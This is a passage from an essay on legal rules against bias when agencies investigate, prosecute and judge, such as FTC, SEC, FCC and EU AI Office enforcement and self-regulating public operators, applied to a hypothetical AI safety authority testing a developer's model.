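| *Jerrico* (1980) | The agency, for less than 1 percent of its budget | Prosecuted | Allowed |

Whether an interest disqualifies an official depends on its size, on whether it belongs to the official or to the institution, and on whether the official judges or only prosecutes. A personal interest as small as $12 has disqualified a judge. An institutional interest apparently disqualifies a judge only if it is substantial and the judge is responsible for the institution's money. A prosecutor can have an interest that might disqualify a judge, as long as someone neutral decides the case. Whether one agency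 may both investigate and adjudicate is a separate question, and *Withrow* generally allows it.

The size of a financial interest has to be measured against the institution's budget. If Congress let CAISSI fine developers and keep the proceeds on top of its $10 million a year, a single $7 million fine would be 41 percent of its income, about the same share as in Monroeville. Congress can easily prevent this by sending all fines to the Treasury.

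These tests are harder to apply to an agency that depends on a developer's model. If the Authority fined Alder, an accountant could calculate what share of the Authority's budget came from the fine. It would be harder to measure the harm to the Authority from losing a model that its staff use every day. The American cases suggest asking who would bear that harm and whether the same person decides the case. If the official who judges Alder also manages the office that would have to work without Alder's model, that official's position is close to that of the mayor of Monroeville.

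### The fair-minded and informed observer

English law automatically disqualifies judges who are parties to a case or have a financial interest in it. A non-financial interest can also disqualify a judge. In 1998 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set aside its own decision on the extradition of the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. It did so because one of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, chaired a charity connected with Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case.

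When an interest is less direct, judges use the test from *Porter v Magill* (2001). They imagine a fair-minded and informed observer and ask whether that observer, having considered the facts, would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias. English judges had previously asked whether they themselves saw a real danger of bias. The Lords moved to an outsider's view because judges may be too ready to trust other judges.

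The facts of *Porter* resemble those of the Authority's case against Alder. Westminster City Council, under its leader Shirley Porter, had sold council homes in marginal wards, hoping to gain Conservative voters. The auditor John Magill investigated, announced his provisional findings at a press conference, and later decided that Porter and others owed the council about £31 million. The Lords thought the press conference was a mistake, but not one that would make the observer see a real possibility of bias. The councillors had also received a full rehearing in the High Court.

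Judges assume the observer knows a good deal, including how the institution works and what safeguards it has, and this tends to help the official. A newspaper reader who saw only the press conference might well have thought that Magill had made up his mind, but the observer knows that he called his findings provisional and then heard the councillors' answers.

The English test suits AI agencies better than a purely financial one because it can cover a contract, a rival product or years of work on a system. But it is less predictable, since sensible judges can disagree about what the imagined observer would think. If an agency keeps its test questions and contracts secret, a company objecting to bias may not be able to show the judge the facts that the observer is supposed to know.

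### Ministers who decide on their own projects

Governments often have to approve or reject projects they want themselves, such as a road or a new town. If judges applied the rule about mayors strictly, hardly any minister could decide. Judges dealt with this problem in different ways in three well-known cases.

*Franklin v Minister of Town and Country Planning* (1948) concerned the plan of the minister, Lewis Silkin, to build a new town at Stevenage, north of London. In 1946, before Parliament had passed the law that would allow it, he told a hostile public meeting there that the town would go ahead. After the law passed, he published a draft order, an inspector heard objections at a public inquiry, and Silkin confirmed the order. The objectors argued that he had made up his mind before hearing them.

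This was probably true, at least in the ordinary sense. The House of Lords nevertheless upheld the order because it regarded the decision as administrative, not judicial. Silkin had to genuinely consider the objections and the inspector's report, but he did not have to be impartial between the objectors and his own policy.

In *Gullapalli Nageswara Rao* (1959), India's Supreme Court reached the opposite result. The state of Andhra Pradesh planned to take bus routes from private companies and give them to a public corporation. The law required the state government to hear the companies' objections first. The secretary of the transport department heard them, and the chief minister then made the decision. The court held that the government had to act quasi-judicially here, and that the secretary's department was in substance a party to the dispute. It also objected that one person had heard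 the companies and another had made the decision.

The state held new hearings, this time before the chief minister, who was also responsible for transport. In a second case, the Supreme Court allowed this, reasoning that a secretary is part of a department, whereas a minister is only responsible for it. The distinction is not very convincing, because a minister who has promised voters a public bus service probably wants the scheme to succeed at least as much as the department's secretary does. The new arrangement did at least let the companies argue their case to the person who would decide it.

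*Alconbury* (2001) combined several English planning disputes, including one about a former airfield owned by the Ministry of Defence and another about a road scheme from the deciding minister's own department. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people the right to have an "independent and impartial tribunal" decide their civil rights. A lower court held that the minister's power to decide such cases was incompatible with this right.

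The House of Lords agreed that the minister was not an impartial tribunal but unanimously allowed him to decide. It held that the process as a whole satisfied Article 6 because planning policy was a matter for someone answerable to Parliament, an inspector had normally held a public inquiry into the facts, and the High Court could check that the minister had acted lawfully.

These differences come partly from the law each court had to apply. In *Franklin*, the result followed from classifying the decision as administrative. The Indian judges classified a similar kind of decision as quasi-judicial, mainly because the bus companies had a legal right to a hearing and stood to lose existing businesses. By the time of *Alconbury*, the classification mattered less because the Convention also applied to administrative decisions about civil rights, and the Lords asked instead whether the courts had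 enough control over the result.

The type of decision also matters. Nobody can be neutral about whether Britain needs a new town in the way that a judge can be neutral about whether someone was speeding. This helps to explain why limited court review was enough in *Alconbury*, while an entirely new trial was not enough in *Ward*. The mayor in *Ward* was deciding whether a particular driver had committed an offence, and no policy required him to want a conviction.

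An AI agency's choice of where to build a public computing centre would be like choosing the site of a new town, and its leaders could reasonably follow their own policy. An agency that finds Alder's model refused only 98.6 percent of harmful requests in one run is making a finding of fact about one company. The harder decision is whether the average or the worst run counts. An agency could make that choice openly, as policy, before testing anyone. If it waits until it has Alder's results, its choice of rule also decides whether Alder fails, and the argument from *Alconbury* becomes much weaker.

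### When nobody else can decide

The rule of necessity is an exception to all these tests. It lets an interested official decide a case when no one else legally can. Taft acknowledged the exception in *Tumey* but did not apply it, because Ohio had other judges who did not profit from convictions.

*Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), an English case that Taft cited, shows how narrow the necessity exception can be. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, had ruled in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares. The losing side could not appeal to the House of Lords until he had signed an order enrolling the decision, and nobody else could sign it. The judges who advised the Lords considered his signature valid because this formality was necessary for the appeal to proceed. Necessity did not excuse the ruling itself, which the Lords set aside although nobody believed that the shares had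 influenced him.

Necessity can allow an official to decide a case despite having an interest in the outcome, but it doesn't make the decision more reliable. Suppose only the Authority's staff have the security clearances to run a classified test, and the model being tested is the Authority's own. The law might let the Authority judge it, but the staff would still have the same reason to prefer the average run to the worst one. A pass would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than a pass from a tester with no stake in the result. A hospital deciding whether to use the model should give the Authority's pass less weight, even if no court would overturn it.

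Legislators can often prevent the problem, because the lack of an alternative decision-maker may come from how they wrote the law. A statute could name a substitute for any case in which the Authority has an interest, and provide for the substitute's staff to get clearances in advance. It is probably too late to do this once a model is waiting for release and only one body can test it.

### The government's share of chip sales to China

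The US government has a financial interest in some of the AI chip exports it licenses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether companies may sell advanced chips to China. In August 2025, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain Chinese sales in a deal to secure licences. Newsday reported that President Trump said he had first wanted 20 percent. A bureau official said that the licences did not list the payment as a condition, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025).

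In December, Trump announced a similar arrangement for the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, with a payment of 25 percent (Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026)). The administration put it into effect in January 2026 by combining an export rule with an import tariff. Under the export rule, the bureau began to judge applications for H200 licences for China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. It also required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips first. The chips come from Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing on their way to China, and the government charges the 25 percent tariff when they enter.

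*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) exempts chips for American data centres, startups, research and most other domestic uses from the tariff. It also rules out the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. The Commerce Secretary recommended the tariff, can add more exemptions, and heads the department that grants the licences.

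The payment may be illegal, because the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) sets out both sides' arguments. Critics can point out that the tariff and the export rule appeared together and fit together. Supporters can answer that the tariff might also apply to some chips that stay in the country, and would not apply to chips made in American factories. The research service found no court decision on what the ban on fees means. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, which may be one reason the government collects the money as an import tax.

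Whatever Congress intended, the ban on fees guards against bias, because a licensing office that cannot charge for its decisions has no financial reason to prefer one answer over another.

As of late 2026, the arrangement exists, but little trade takes place under it. In July, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. But in November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume (The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). Kress gave no reason. China has restricted imports of the H200, and about 600,000 of the chips were reportedly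 sitting in Hong Kong.

A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million. The government could collect more or less than that, because it charges the tariff on a chip's value when the chip enters the United States, whether or not a Chinese customer receives it. Even $600 million every quarter would be less than 0.05 percent of federal revenue, which is over $5 trillion a year. Judged only by size, the government's financial interest looks more like the one in *Jerrico* than the one in *Ward*.

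The interest is also institutional. No official is known to receive a commission, and customs duties normally go to the Treasury, so the bureau's budget does not rise with each licence. But the bureau itself judges each licence application. Congress has exempted its licensing decisions from the usual provisions for court review, so the kind of supervision that reassured the Lords in *Alconbury* is largely missing.

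An American court would therefore be unlikely to disqualify the bureau for bias. It might never hear the argument, because this interest favours the applicant. The mayors' interest hurt the defendants, who could appeal. If the government approves a sale because it wants the money, Nvidia gets its licence and has no reason to challenge the decision. The risk to national security falls on people who are not parties to the application.

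Three unnamed sources told The Information that Kessler had pushed staff to speed up H200 licences (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). This is some evidence of pressure to approve, but it does not show that revenue was the motive. Trump had already promised the sales after a summit with China's president, and Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for them for months. A bureau under that much political pressure might have hurried even if the government had earned nothing from the chips.

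## Agencies that accuse and then judge

The rule about the Ohio mayors does not apply to an agency that sends all its fines to the Treasury, however much its staff want to win. American agencies have judged their own accusations under this arrangement for more than a century, and the Supreme Court has only recently begun to take some of these cases away from them.

### How a case moves through an agency

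The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, took LabMD, a small company that ran a cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, through every stage of its enforcement process. A file with details of about 9,300 patients had leaked because someone in LabMD's billing department had installed file-sharing software on a work computer.

FTC staff began investigating LabMD in 2010. They could demand documents and testimony without first filing a case. In August 2013 they took a proposed complaint to the commissioners, the presidential appointees who head the agency, and the commissioners voted 4–0 to issue it. To do so, they needed only "reason to believe" that LabMD had broken the law.

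The case then went to an administrative law judge, an agency employee who hears the evidence and writes a first decision. FTC lawyers prosecuted, and LabMD's lawyers cross-examined the witnesses. In November 2015 the judge dismissed the complaint because the FTC lawyers had not proved that LabMD's poor security had harmed anyone or was likely to.

The prosecutors appealed to the commissioners. Two of the three who decided the appeal had voted for the complaint in 2013. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency's heads can decide an appeal as if they were making the first decision, so they may weigh the evidence again instead of only looking for the judge's mistakes. In July 2016 the commissioners reversed the judge and ordered LabMD to set up a reasonable data-security programme.

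A court reviewed the decision only after that. Federal appeals courts normally accept an agency's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supports them, even if the judges would have found otherwise. LabMD won in 2018 on a different ground, because the order required it to be reasonable without specifying what it had to do, so no court could have enforced it. By then, LabMD had been out of business for years. An AI agency that ordered Alder to make its model "reasonably safe" could lose in court for the same reason.

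### Separating the staff but not the heads

Under section 554(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the administrative law judge may not discuss disputed facts privately with one side, or work under anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency. Staff who investigated or prosecuted a case may not help decide it or a factually related one, although they may take part openly as witnesses or lawyers. The official who tested Alder's model three times could therefore testify about the results, but could not help the judge write the decision.

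In the same section, Congress deliberately exempted the agency itself and the members of the body that heads it from this separation. The Justice Department's 1947 manual on the Act explained that the same authority is responsible for both bringing and deciding an agency's cases. Without the exemption, the FTC's commissioners would have to give up one of those tasks.

The section also exempts applications for initial licences. If a law required the Authority to approve each new model, the staff who had tested Alder's model could also advise the board on whether to approve it. These protections apply only when a statute requires the agency to decide "on the record" after a hearing. A law that let a cabinet secretary block dangerous releases would probably not trigger them, so if the drafters of the pending American bills wanted to keep investigators separate from the people who decide, they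 would have to write that into the bills.

### What due process forbids

The leading case came from another medical licensing board. In 1973 Wisconsin's Medical Examining Board investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee. It first heard witnesses in a closed session. Larkin's lawyer could attend but could not cross-examine anyone. The board then scheduled a second hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence for practising under another name, splitting fees and letting an unlicensed doctor operate. A federal court stopped that hearing because the board had investigated the charges it was about to judge.

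The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Justice White wrote that officials who judge start with a "presumption of honesty and integrity". Anyone who objects must show that, given how people actually think, combining investigating and judging creates too great a risk of bias. White compared the board to a judge who signs an arrest warrant and later presides at the trial, since deciding that there is enough evidence to proceed is different from deciding that the accused is guilty.

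The comparison is generous to agencies, because a judge who signs a warrant did not choose the suspect, direct the police or announce the arrest. But White also wrote that officials may not judge a case if they have a financial stake in it or have been the target of personal abuse from the accused. He added that there would be a serious constitutional problem if the board's first view of the facts left it no real chance of changing its mind at the second hearing.

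Officials sometimes cross that line. In 1968, while an appeal by the Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools was pending before the FTC, the agency's chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, gave a speech ridiculing advertisements that promised people careers as airline hostesses if they attended charm school. The FTC had accused Cinderella of running similar advertisements. A federal appeals court set aside the FTC's decision and ordered a new one without Dixon's participation. An agency may announce a charge, but a member of the Authority's board who told reporters that Alder had endangered the public would risk having the Authority's decision set aside too.

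*Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) may go further. As Philadelphia's chief prosecutor, Ronald Castille approved seeking the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Almost thirty years later, as Pennsylvania's chief justice, he took part in reinstating the sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court held that someone who was significantly and personally involved in a critical decision to prosecute may not later judge the same case. The securities lawyer Andrew Vollmer argues that this casts doubt on whether commissioners may vote for a complaint and then decide it. His argument seems strong for a commissioner who pushed for the case, but weaker for one who only read a file and voted. The Court did not discuss agencies, and *Withrow* still governs them.

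### Win rates

If accusing a company biased an agency's judgment, the agency might win unusually often before its own judges. *SEC Wins With In-House Judges*, a 2015 Wall Street Journal article by Jean Eaglesham, reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) won against about 90 percent of defendants before its own administrative law judges from October 2010 to March 2015, but only 69 percent in federal court. On appeal, the commissioners sided with the agency against 53 of 56 defendants. Lillian McEwen, a former SEC judge, told the newspaper that the chief judge had questioned her loyalty because she ruled for defendants too often. The SEC's inspector general later investigated and found no evidence of improper pressure.

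The SEC chose where to bring most of these cases, and that choice alone could explain the gap. Suppose that agency judges and court judges are equally fair. Both find for the agency in 95 percent of its strong cases and in half of its close ones. If the agency sends more of its strong cases to its own judges, it will win more often there:

| Where the agency brings 100 cases | Strong cases | Close cases | Wins |
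|---|---|---|---|
| Before its own judges | 80 | 20 | 86 |
| In court | 40 | 60 | 68 |

Urska Velikonja (2017), in *Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?*, re-examined SEC cases from fiscal years 2007 to 2015 and found no robust relationship between where the SEC brought a contested case and whether it won. This is better evidence than the raw comparison of win rates, and it makes a large bias among SEC judges less likely.

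An agency's judges can be biased even if its win rate isn't unusually high, because most defendants settle. A company that expects a harsh judge may accept a heavy fine in a case it could have won before a neutral one. The case never reaches a decision, so the bias makes settlements larger without raising the win rate. Settlement can also lower the win rate. Both sides tend to settle when they can see who will win, so the cases that remain are disproportionately close ones. A fair judge might then rule for the agency only half the time, even if the agency had been right to bring nearly every case.

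The FTC's record is harder to explain away. Joshua Wright, then a commissioner, said in 2015 that for nearly two decades the commissioners had sided with their staff in every appeal from an administrative law judge, reversing the judge whenever the staff had lost. LabMD's case fitted the pattern the following year. Wright slightly overstated the pattern, since the commissioners dropped some charges in cases they otherwise upheld, including a 2014 case about pipe fittings.

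Case selection explains part of this, since the commissioners vote on every complaint and can reject weak ones. But it does not fully explain the reversals, because in those cases a judge who had heard the witnesses had already decided that the staff's case failed. The commissioners may have been right, particularly if the dispute was about policy or law. Appeals courts offer a partial check, and an earlier study by Wright and Angela Diveley found that these courts reversed the FTC's antitrust decisions more often than those of ordinary federal judges. The cases were not identical, so this is at most suggestive evidence against the claim that the commissioners' expertise explains their record.

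An agency's heads can also vacate a ruling against the agency. The Consumer Product Safety Commission pursued Leachco, a small Oklahoma company, for four years over an alleged product hazard. After a full hearing, the administrative law judge ruled for the company. According to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, the agency vacated the ruling so that future defendants could not rely on it, then dropped the case. The foundation represented Leachco and opposes much of what such agencies do, so its account of the motive needs some caution.

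### Fines that need a jury

Until recently, a company that objected to an agency's structure on constitutional grounds usually had to finish its case before the agency before a court would hear the objection. Axon, which makes police body cameras, faced an FTC complaint about its purchase of a competitor. In *Axon v. FTC* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed Axon to take its constitutional objections straight to a federal district court. Justice Kagan reasoned that a later appeal could not undo the harm of going through an illegitimate proceeding. The Court did not decide whether the FTC's structure was unconstitutional.

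A year later, *SEC v. Jarkesy* took away one of the SEC's main powers, imposing penalties for securities fraud through its own proceedings. The SEC had found that George Jarkesy, a hedge-fund manager, had committed fraud, and had imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Court ruled that he had a right to a jury. The Seventh Amendment guarantees juries in "Suits at common law", and the majority thought securities fraud was close to the fraud that courts had always tried. The majority also considered that penalties punish people instead of restoring what someone lost.

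AT&T and Verizon sold access to their customers' locations, through intermediaries, to businesses such as roadside-assistance services. News reports in 2018 revealed serious security failures. In one case, a Missouri sheriff got location data by uploading irrelevant documents in place of legal authorisation. Staff at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated, and the agency sent each company a notice of the charges. After considering their written replies, it issued penalty orders of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon. No judge heard any witnesses before the FCC issued the orders. The FCC can hold a formal hearing before an administrative law judge, but in practice it does not.

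In *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld this system by eight votes to one because the orders did not oblige anyone to pay. A company that ignores an order owes no interest, and the FCC cannot seize its property or hold the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. To collect the money, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the case to a jury as if the FCC had never found any facts. AT&T and Verizon had paid immediately and then appealed. Justice Thomas agreed with the majority about the Seventh Amendment, but would have refunded them because they had believed in good faith that they had to pay.

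The FCC can still accuse a company and reach its own conclusion, but its findings of fact are no longer final if the company refuses to accept them. Few other statutes work this way, as Matthew Lee Wiener explains in *A Small Win for Agency Adjudication* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Courts review most agencies' findings under the deferential standard that LabMD faced.

### What is left for an AI regulator

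Congress could copy the FCC's design for an AI agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), at least eleven other statutes already have similar procedures. The essential features are a fresh jury trial before a company has to pay, no interest or penalty for waiting, and a ban on using the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. The ban would be especially important if Alder needed the same agency's approval for its next model. Even with the ban, the agency could consider the underlying facts again, as the FCC can. The phone companies said that no carrier wants to "thumb its nose at its principal regulator", and a developer waiting for a licence would be even more reluctant to do so.

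Another drawback is delay. The Justice Department may take years to sue, or decide not to, and Alder would probably have retired the model by the time of a trial. Congress could shorten the wait by letting the agency's own lawyers sue. It could also let an accused company choose at the start between the agency's judge and a jury. A company that chose the agency's judge would have little basis for claiming that the government had denied it a jury.

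An agency may still be able to impose some fines that bind immediately. The Court has never fully defined the exception for "public rights", which are claims that Congress may let an agency decide. Most lower courts now ask whether a claim closely resembles one that courts heard in the 18th century. A charge that Alder lied to customers about its safety tests resembles fraud, and a charge that it failed to take reasonable care resembles negligence. One appeals court saw the FCC's case against AT&T as similar to negligence. A regulator that enforced a general duty of care would therefore probably need a jury to impose a fine.

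The Authority's 99 percent rule has no obvious counterpart in 18th-century law. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to fine employers without a jury for breaking detailed workplace safety rules, and *Jarkesy* distinguished that decision without overruling it. Detailed technical rules would therefore give an AI agency a better chance of having its fines upheld, and would avoid the vagueness that led a court to vacate the order against LabMD. Penalties for breaking export controls may be even safer from challenge, since foreign commerce is a traditional area of public rights.

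The Supreme Court may soon change these odds. On November 10, 2026, it heard a case about Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm that the Labor Department fined half a million dollars over its treatment of migrant workers. Bloomberg Tax's *Justices to Review DOL Agency Judges' Power Over Work Visas* (2026) reported that the appeals court had held that the department's administrative law judges lacked the power to enforce the visa programme's rules. In *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards, LLC* (2026), the justices agreed to consider whether the Constitution allows such proceedings and whether Congress authorised them.

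The justices seemed divided at the hearing. The government's lawyer, Sarah Harris, called sending all civil penalties to the courts "the nuclear option" and predicted that much of the law would go unenforced, according to NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026). The Court could also rule for the farm on the narrower ground that this statute never gave the department the power, which would give the designers of an AI agency very little guidance.

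All of these disputes concern money. The Seventh Amendment does not guarantee a jury for orders that judges traditionally made without one, such as injunctions, so an agency could probably still accuse Alder of breaking a safety rule and then suspend its model, subject to the usual deferential review. For a frontier developer, a suspension of several months could easily cost more than a fine.

### Judges the president can dismiss

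Commissioners who judge their own agency's cases also have to think about keeping their jobs. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held six to three that this protection was unconstitutional.

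The majority overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from removal without cause on the ground that their work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative". Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an agency applying a law to private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it", and that this includes judging cases in-house. The term "quasi-judicial" still usefully describes what such bodies do, but doing that work no longer protects the people who run them from removal.

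Roberts argues that presidential control of commissioners improves accountability, because voters know whom to blame for a bad decision. Such control is more attractive for policy choices, such as which AI risks deserve attention first, than for deciding whether Alder failed a test. A commissioner who votes against a company that the president favours, or clears one that he dislikes, can now lose the job for it. The president also controls the Justice Department, so under the FCC's system he could stop the government from suing to collect a penalty, though he could not dismiss the jury.

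On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of that institution's history. It did not decide whether the president may dismiss judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor asked why those courts should be different if judging cases inside the executive branch is itself executive power. Job protection for administrative law judges is also in doubt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Under current law, an agency can remove one of these judges only for good cause that a separate board has confirmed.

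Congress can still regulate how an agency decides. It could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or require more than a bare majority vote to find a violation. On a board divided between the political parties, a supermajority rule might prevent the president's appointees from ruling against Alder on their own. It would also make it easier for a minority to block a justified penalty.

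### The European Commission as accuser and judge

Europe combines the roles more openly. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order them to reduce risks and fine them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Procedural rules came into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

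The Commission wrote those rules itself, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can test a model before it opens a case, and can demand access to source code, model weights or anything else that the developer's employees can use. If it then wants to fine the developer, it sends its preliminary findings, and the developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing and submit evidence. The Commission then adopts a decision or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if, for example, it had relied on misleading information.

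After receiving the findings, the developer can see the documents they cite, with confidential material removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, but are not allowed to share it with their client. The Commission does not disclose its internal documents, so if its staff had argued for months about whether to count the average or the worst run, Alder would probably see the test results but not the argument.

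The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must first consider their ties to AI companies, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer may object to an appointment. These rules help prevent bias from a competitor or the developer, but they do less about the Commission's own wish to win, since the Commission chooses the experts and decides what follows from their results.

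In urgent cases the Commission can act before it has opened a case. If a model threatens serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission may keep it off the market on the basis of a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a violation. The Commission, which would also bring any formal charges, can therefore restrict the model before the developer has answered them.

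European law relies on the courts to correct the European Commission's decisions afterwards. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Court of Justice of the European Union has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the Commission's fines and can cancel, reduce or increase them. A developer that appeals therefore risks a larger fine.

The main authority for this approach is *Menarini v. Italy* (2011). Italy's competition authority had fined Menarini, a maker of diabetes tests, €6 million for fixing prices and sharing the market. The company complained to the European Court of Human Rights that it had never had a hearing before an independent tribunal with full power over the case. The court agreed that a fine this severe counted as a criminal penalty under the European Convention on Human Rights, but it found no violation, by six votes to one. It held that an administrative body may impose such a fine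 if a court can later examine every question of fact and law and overturn the decision.

American judges rejected a similar argument in *Ward*, but the village's finances in that case depended on convictions. The Italian authority's only possible fault was that it had investigated the case it decided. A later court can more easily correct that kind of bias if it actually re-examines everything.

The judges in *Menarini* disagreed mainly about whether the Italian courts had done so. Those courts had said they could not replace the authority's technical judgments with their own. The majority thought they had still checked those judgments closely enough, but the dissenting judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, did not. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice held in *KME* that judges may not use the Commission's discretion as a reason to avoid an in-depth review of the law and the facts.

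That promise would be hard to keep in an AI case. A judge can easily recalculate Alder's fine, but checking a claim that its model could help someone break into a power grid takes experts, computing power and access to the model. If the judge relies on the Commission's tests, the court has the legal power to review everything but in practice reviews much less. The AI Act's "unlimited jurisdiction" also applies only to fines. When the Commission orders a developer to withdraw a model, the court can annul an unlawful order but cannot replace it with a milder one.

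## Agencies that judge systems they run themselves

A developer can challenge a European Commission fine in court, but an agency that clears its own system faces no such challenge, and critics expect it to be lenient. Direct measurements of this leniency are lacking, but there is some evidence from power plants, waterworks and nuclear reactors, and most of it supports the critics.

### Why an operator might be lenient

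If the Authority finds that its own report-sorting model broke the 99 percent rule, it faces embarrassment and has to pay for a replacement, and its analysts fall behind in the meantime. If the model were Alder's, Alder would bear these consequences instead.

The Authority also controls the evidence. Its staff decide when to test, which logs to keep, and whether a bad result comes from the model or from faulty test equipment. After three runs, they might try a fourth, get 99.4 percent and conclude, perhaps correctly, that the failing run was a glitch. The staff can simply do a fourth run, whereas Alder would have had to argue for one.

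The Authority also has no opponent when it judges its own model. If it clears the model, the people whom the model might harm will probably never learn that the model was in question. Even if they did, a court challenge might fail, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to act on a possible violation.

When an agency judges its own system, the lack of an opponent who would appeal a lenient decision may matter more than the agency's motive to be lenient. Every agency is sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict, but outsiders can correct only the mistakes that hurt someone who can appeal. Even an unbiased Authority would therefore end up with a record that leans towards leniency in its own cases, because its staff would quickly challenge any wrongful failure, while its wrongful clearances would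 stand.

The argument is weakest on what an operator stands to lose, because the operator also suffers if its system goes badly wrong. The people who run a reactor, for example, work closest to it. But switching a system off causes a certain and immediate loss, whereas an accident may never happen, or may happen under the next director. An agency is therefore most likely to be lenient with its own system when the risk is uncertain, distant or borne mostly by other people.

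### Public and private polluters

The best statistics come from pollution control. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro 2015) compares public and private owners of similar facilities under two American laws. For the Clean Air Act, it uses records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it uses records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, 89 percent of which were owned by governments.

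The table gives the study's estimates for a publicly owned facility compared with a similar private one. The estimates are adjusted for differences between the facilities, such as size and past violations, for the income, unemployment and racial make-up of the surrounding county, and for differences between states and years.

| Outcome | Estimated gap for public facilities | Statistically significant? |
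|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules in a given year | 9 percent more likely | Yes |
| Being a "high-priority" clean-air violator | 20 percent more likely | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14 percent more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29 percent more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean-air violation | 1 percent less likely | No |
| A fine after a clean-air violation | 20 percent less likely | Yes |
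| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

Some of these gaps are smaller than they look. Only about 5 percent of the plants and hospitals were high-priority violators, so a 20 percent increase means about one more facility in every hundred. The clean-air gap in violations was also no longer statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large facility, possibly because the facilities then differed too much for a fair comparison.

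Of the three results on punishment, only the one about fines is solid. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the drinking-water result counts too, because their data cover nearly every large utility in the country rather than a sample. Their argument isn't fully convincing, since luck still affects which utilities a regulator punishes in a given year.

A regulator might spare a public body for several reasons. It may rely on that body's services, or see its managers as fellow public servants. If it fines a city's waterworks, the people it is supposed to protect pay the fine, and it can't close the waterworks. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of legal battles over whether its Tellico Dam complied with environmental law, and then got Congress to exempt the dam.

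Part of the gap in fines may exist because the law sometimes limits what regulators can fine a public body. But the study may also understate leniency, because it counts only violations that regulators recorded. If they overlook more violations at public facilities, the true gap in compliance is wider.

An agency has a weaker conflict of interest when it judges another government body than when it judges itself. Local governments owned most of the public facilities in the study, while the regulators were federal and state officials. An official who fines a town's waterworks doesn't lose a tool or have to admit a mistake. If regulators hesitate even then, an operator would probably hesitate more in its own case. The study can't confirm this extrapolation because it doesn't separate federal regulators' decisions from those of state regulators. A comparison of how leniently states treat state-owned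 and town-owned plants would come closer to testing self-judgment.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to continue the US nuclear weapons programme, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that these duties were incompatible in a single agency. Walker and Wellock wrote as historians for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work and may have an interest in an unflattering view of its predecessor. However, such a bias would not easily account for the episodes they describe.

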